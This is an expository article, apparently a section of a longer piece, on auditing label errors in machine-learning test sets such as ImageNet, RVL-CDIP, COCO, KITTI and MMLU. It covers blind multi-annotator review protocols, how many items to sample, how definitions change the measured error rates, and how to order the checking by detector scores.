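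They suggest that larger models learn the systematic errors in the training labels and repeat them on the test set. This may well be true, but the way they chose the images could also produce part of the reversal. A prediction can't match both the original label and the corrected one, so a model that does well on one list tends to do badly on the other. ResNet-50's predictions also determined which images people checked and which corrections they could confirm, which favours models that make similar predictions. Size can't be the whole explanation, because two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries ranked 2nd and 28th on the corrected labels.

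The CIFAR-10 result is even weaker. VGG-11 did better than the larger VGG-19 on the corrected labels, but the comparison used only 18 images.

### A protocol for checking labels

To find out which labels are wrong, the people who check them must be free to disagree with both the dataset and the detector. A sound procedure could have six steps:

1. Write guidelines that define every class and settle the boundary cases, then try them on a small batch.
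2. Mix the flagged items with a random sample of unflagged ones, and hide the assigned label, the score and the flag.
3. Have at least three people judge each item independently.
4. Let them choose more than one label, "no valid label" or "unsure".
5. Have an experienced annotator settle the disagreements, or have the annotators discuss them, and keep the original votes.
6. Report the error rates of the flagged and unflagged items separately.

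Guidelines usually need revision once the work has started. Larson and Leach found scanned cheques in both the "budget" and "invoice" categories of RVL-CDIP. Cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages they sampled and 3.8% of the invoices, so they ruled that a cheque is a budget document. They revised such rules throughout two years of checking. After each change, labels judged under earlier rules need rechecking.

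Hiding the assigned label matters because people tend to confirm what they see. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators name objects with and without a proposed class. Seeing a proposed class made annotators more likely to choose it in Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, two sets of everyday photographs, but had little or no effect in KITTI, a set of street scenes. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people reviewed translation errors that others had marked. The researchers had added false marks, and reviewers left a median of 8.8% of them unchanged for Chinese–English and 13.5% for English–German. Reviewing existing marks still increased agreement between separate groups of annotators, so it can improve labels even though some mistakes remain.

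Annotators choosing among 1,000 classes may need suggestions, so Northcutt and colleagues showed them two candidates without revealing which was the assigned label. In *TalkTag* (2026), which marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech, a reviewer similarly saw annotations from people and from the model without knowing their source, and rated each as correct, incorrect, ambiguous or unsure. On new transcripts, the researchers reviewed all 854 utterances in which the model had marked an error and a random 2,200 of those it had left unchanged.

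### How many items to check

If a hand check of n random items finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of finding no errors at a true error rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n. For 300 items, the limit is about 1%.

A language model audited the 1,533 items in *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, and people then read 119 of the items it had not flagged. They found no errors in the reference answers. If the 119 were chosen at random, this limits the error rate among unflagged items to about 2.5%, so if 1,400 items were unflagged, up to 35 could still be wrong. The check does not limit the share of all errors that the model missed.

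Suppose a team has 60 person-hours to check a test set of 10,000 items. Three people spend a minute each on every item they check, and one item in five needs another three person-minutes of discussion. That averages 3.6 person-minutes per item, so the team can check 1,000 items. It checks the 700 most suspect items and a random 300 of the rest.

| Group | Items | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
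|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspect | 700 | 700 | 280 | 280 |
| All others | 9,300 | 300 | 6 | 186 (95% interval: about 70 to 400) |

The best estimate is 466 errors, or 4.7% of the test set, with a range of 3.5% to 6.8%. Using the ranking, the team found about 60% of them, with a range of 41% to 80%. If the team had spent all 60 hours on the 1,000 most suspect items, it might have corrected a few dozen more labels, but it would have had no estimate of how many errors were left.

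Precise estimates of low error rates need larger samples. To measure a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, the team would have to check roughly 750 random items. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend exact confidence intervals, because the approximation in many textbooks works badly for rates near zero. They also warn against estimating quality from flagged items alone or treating related labels as independent. For example, someone checking boxes drawn around objects should sample whole images instead of single boxes.

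Sometimes a team only has to decide whether a batch is good enough. Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling for this, which can require checking up to 50% fewer items than estimating the error rate. For example, the team could check 181 random items from a large batch and reject the batch if more than four labels are wrong. There would be less than a 5% chance of rejecting a batch with 1% of its labels wrong, and less than a 5% chance of accepting one with 5% wrong.

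### ImageNet: one test set, several error rates

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough review of ImageNet's validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects in all 50,000 images and gave each object a class. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

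The team first asked annotators to label every object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team then changed the rule to cover only objects that people notice at first glance. It added more rules to settle questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. Some corrections required research. The team traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah to establish that it showed a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake.

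Different reviews of the same images give very different error rates.

| Review | What people judged | Labels counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowdworkers | 5,440 flagged images | 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, experts | 1,934 flagged and unflagged images | nearly 20% |
| *Are we done with ImageNet?* | classes proposed by models | 15.7% |
| Volkov and colleagues | all objects noticeable at first glance | about 12% |

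Much of the difference comes from how the reviews define an error. Northcutt and colleagues' experts counted an image as an error when a second class was also present, while Volkov and colleagues did not. Without those images, the error rate they found is about 9%. The reviewers also judged some images differently. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compared the last two reviews image by image and found that they agreed on only 86% of the images about whether the original label was right.

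The new labels raised the measured accuracy of models trained on ImageNet by up to 1.2 percentage points, and that of multimodal language models, which handle both text and images, by 5 to 6 points. The original labels apparently favoured models trained to follow ImageNet's conventions. The new scoring is also more lenient, because it accepts any of the objects in an image as a correct answer, so the new and old scores aren't directly comparable.

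### Documents and names: repeated mistakes

Larson and Leach's team of seven students inspected all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP. The pages with faulty labels fall into three groups: 5.2% of all pages fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belong in a different one, and 1.5% fit several, including the assigned one. Without the last group, the error rate is 9.0%. By category, it ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters, and 84% of the relabelled letters were memos.

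An earlier sample of 16,000 training pages gave 8.1%, compared with 9.0% for the full training set. Larson and Leach suggest that some patterns become visible only after reading thousands of pages. CoNLL-2003 has a similar problem with sports team names, where a checker who sees one sentence at a time may accept a label that conflicts with those in other sentences.

Repeated mistakes are also the hardest for a detector to find. Larson and Leach applied confident learning to the RVL-CDIP test set, and it found only 10% to 23% of the wrong or uncertain labels, depending on the model. It found the fewest with the most accurate model. One group of pages contains only a notice that the image is not available online. No category fits these pages, but most are labelled "advertisement", and all 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every such page in the test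 set.

### Object detection: labels that don't exist

Object-detection models draw a box around each object in an image and name its class. In a 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated four object-detection benchmarks, with at least 11 people judging each object. The table gives the number of problems they found as a percentage of the original boxes.

| Dataset | Missing objects | Badly placed boxes | Wrong classes |
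|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, street scenes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| COCO, everyday scenes | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| KITTI, street scenes | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Pascal VOC, everyday scenes | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% |

Nearly all the problems are missing objects or badly placed boxes, while those in ImageNet and RVL-CDIP are wrong classes. An object without a box has no label to score, so a method for finding errors has to look for objects that a model predicts but the dataset lacks. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* that even the best methods of this kind missed up to 66% of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian annotations.

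The largest figures are partly due to a change in the labelling guidelines. KITTI's original annotators left out objects in areas marked "don't care", and COCO's sometimes drew one box around a group. Penquitt and colleagues labelled every visible object. If they count only objects at least 40 pixels high that most annotators agreed on, the figure for COCO's missing objects falls from 44.1% to 7.3%. The models' scores changed with the new annotations, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

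Another corrected version of Pascal VOC shows how much the error counts depend on such rules. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version adds 3,215 missing objects but corrects only 53 badly placed boxes and 13 wrong classes. Penquitt and colleagues found a similar number of missing objects (3,654), but 2,210 badly placed boxes and 52 wrong classes.

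### Benchmarks for language models

In a question-and-answer benchmark, the official answer serves as the label. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, contain errors. It also describes an audit of 14 Arabic benchmarks in which language models flagged suspicious questions for native speakers to review. The audit removed up to 3.1% of the items in a benchmark. For its own evaluation, the *Jais 3* team reviewed every item on which at least one of several strong models disagreed with the official answer. This catches more errors than reviewing a single model's failures, but it misses any wrong official answer that all the models give.

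Manual audits that don't rely on flags can find different kinds of fault. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), people inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged about 30 invalid. Only about one had a wrong official answer, and one was ambiguous. The other 28 had grading problems, which can make an automatic grader reject a correct response. A benchmark's error rate is hard to interpret without a list of what counts as an error. The first 100 questions are also not a random sample.

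*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined medical calculations whose official answers came partly from GPT-4. Automated checks flagged problems in 40 of the 55 question types. In one, the code for a coma score counted a value twice. Another asked for a correction used for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. The paper suggests keeping such questions and changing the official answer to "not applicable". A physician reviewed seven suspicious cases from their own specialty. These cases help explain the errors, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to establish an error rate.

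### Mistakes by the people who check

Even checked labels can have many errors. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) had an expert read each of 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and record facts about its dataset, such as who had labelled it. A second expert reviewed the entries and corrected mistakes. The researchers then re-examined 100 of these entries, aided by answers from GPT-4.1 mini, and judged 26% of them wrong. In many cases, both experts had accepted that a model produced annotations that people had written.

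That figure shouldn't be applied to other kinds of labels, because finding a detail in a long paper is a different task from recognising a dog, and the model's answers may have influenced the final judgments. But other reviews missed errors too. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) applied automatic checks to a railway dataset that had already passed a manual inspection, and found errors in 2.18% of 1.65 million annotation elements. After Penquitt and colleagues' re-annotation, experts found that 4% to 12% of the visible objects were still missing from the labels, depending on the dataset.

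When label errors are rare, a few mistakes by checkers can distort the measured error rate. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong, and one checker catches 90% of them but also rejects 2% of the correct ones. The checker will report an error rate of 0.9% + 1.98% ≈ 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. With a majority vote of three such checkers who err independently, the reported rate falls to about 1.1%. More votes don't help when the checkers misread a guideline in the same way.

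Experts often disagree as well. Northcutt and colleagues' reviewers gave different verdicts on 23% of the images before discussing them. Discussion can settle such cases, but it can also hide valid disagreement. Volkov and colleagues describe a test on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators, who then adopted or added the model's answer about half the time. In an earlier review, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the same group showed annotators the top 20 model predictions for every image. This prevented many omissions, but the group acknowledges that it may have biased the labels towards what models recognise.

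Careful checking is also slow. Northcutt and colleagues spent only $1,623 on crowdworkers for all ten datasets, at about five seconds per judgment. Their experts took an average of 67 seconds per image and were better at noticing when neither suggested label was right. Crowdworkers more often chose one of the two anyway, for example calling a camel spider a scorpion because it clearly wasn't a tick. In the KITTI pedestrian study, drawing a box took 44 seconds, and collecting 11 yes-or-no judgments on it took another 38. The full procedure for confirming that a box held a pedestrian took 125 seconds.

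### Using scores to order the work

People can't check every label with this much care, so the order in which they check matters. In the RVL-CDIP test set, 11.8% of the labels were faulty or uncertain. Among the 4,719 pages that confident learning ranked as most suspect, the share was 35% to 40%, depending on the model. Someone who checks those pages first would find about three times as many such labels per hour as someone checking in random order, even though most of those pages have correct labels.

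*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports a larger gain on 373 MMLU questions that experts had already reviewed, finding flaws in nine. One combination of methods flagged 11 questions, four of which were flawed. That is 15 times the rate expected by chance, but the other seven flags were false alarms, and the methods missed five flawed questions. These figures are uncertain because there were so few flaws. The paper recommends using the scores to decide what to review first, not to find every flaw.

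A team can work down such a ranking in batches and compare the error rate in each batch with the rate in its random sample of unflagged items. Once the two rates are about equal, following the ranking is no better than checking items at random. A hard item with a correct label stays in the test set, however low its score, and a mislabelled item can usually stay too once someone has corrected its label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* recommends that developers then report accuracy on the corrected labels next to the original figure.
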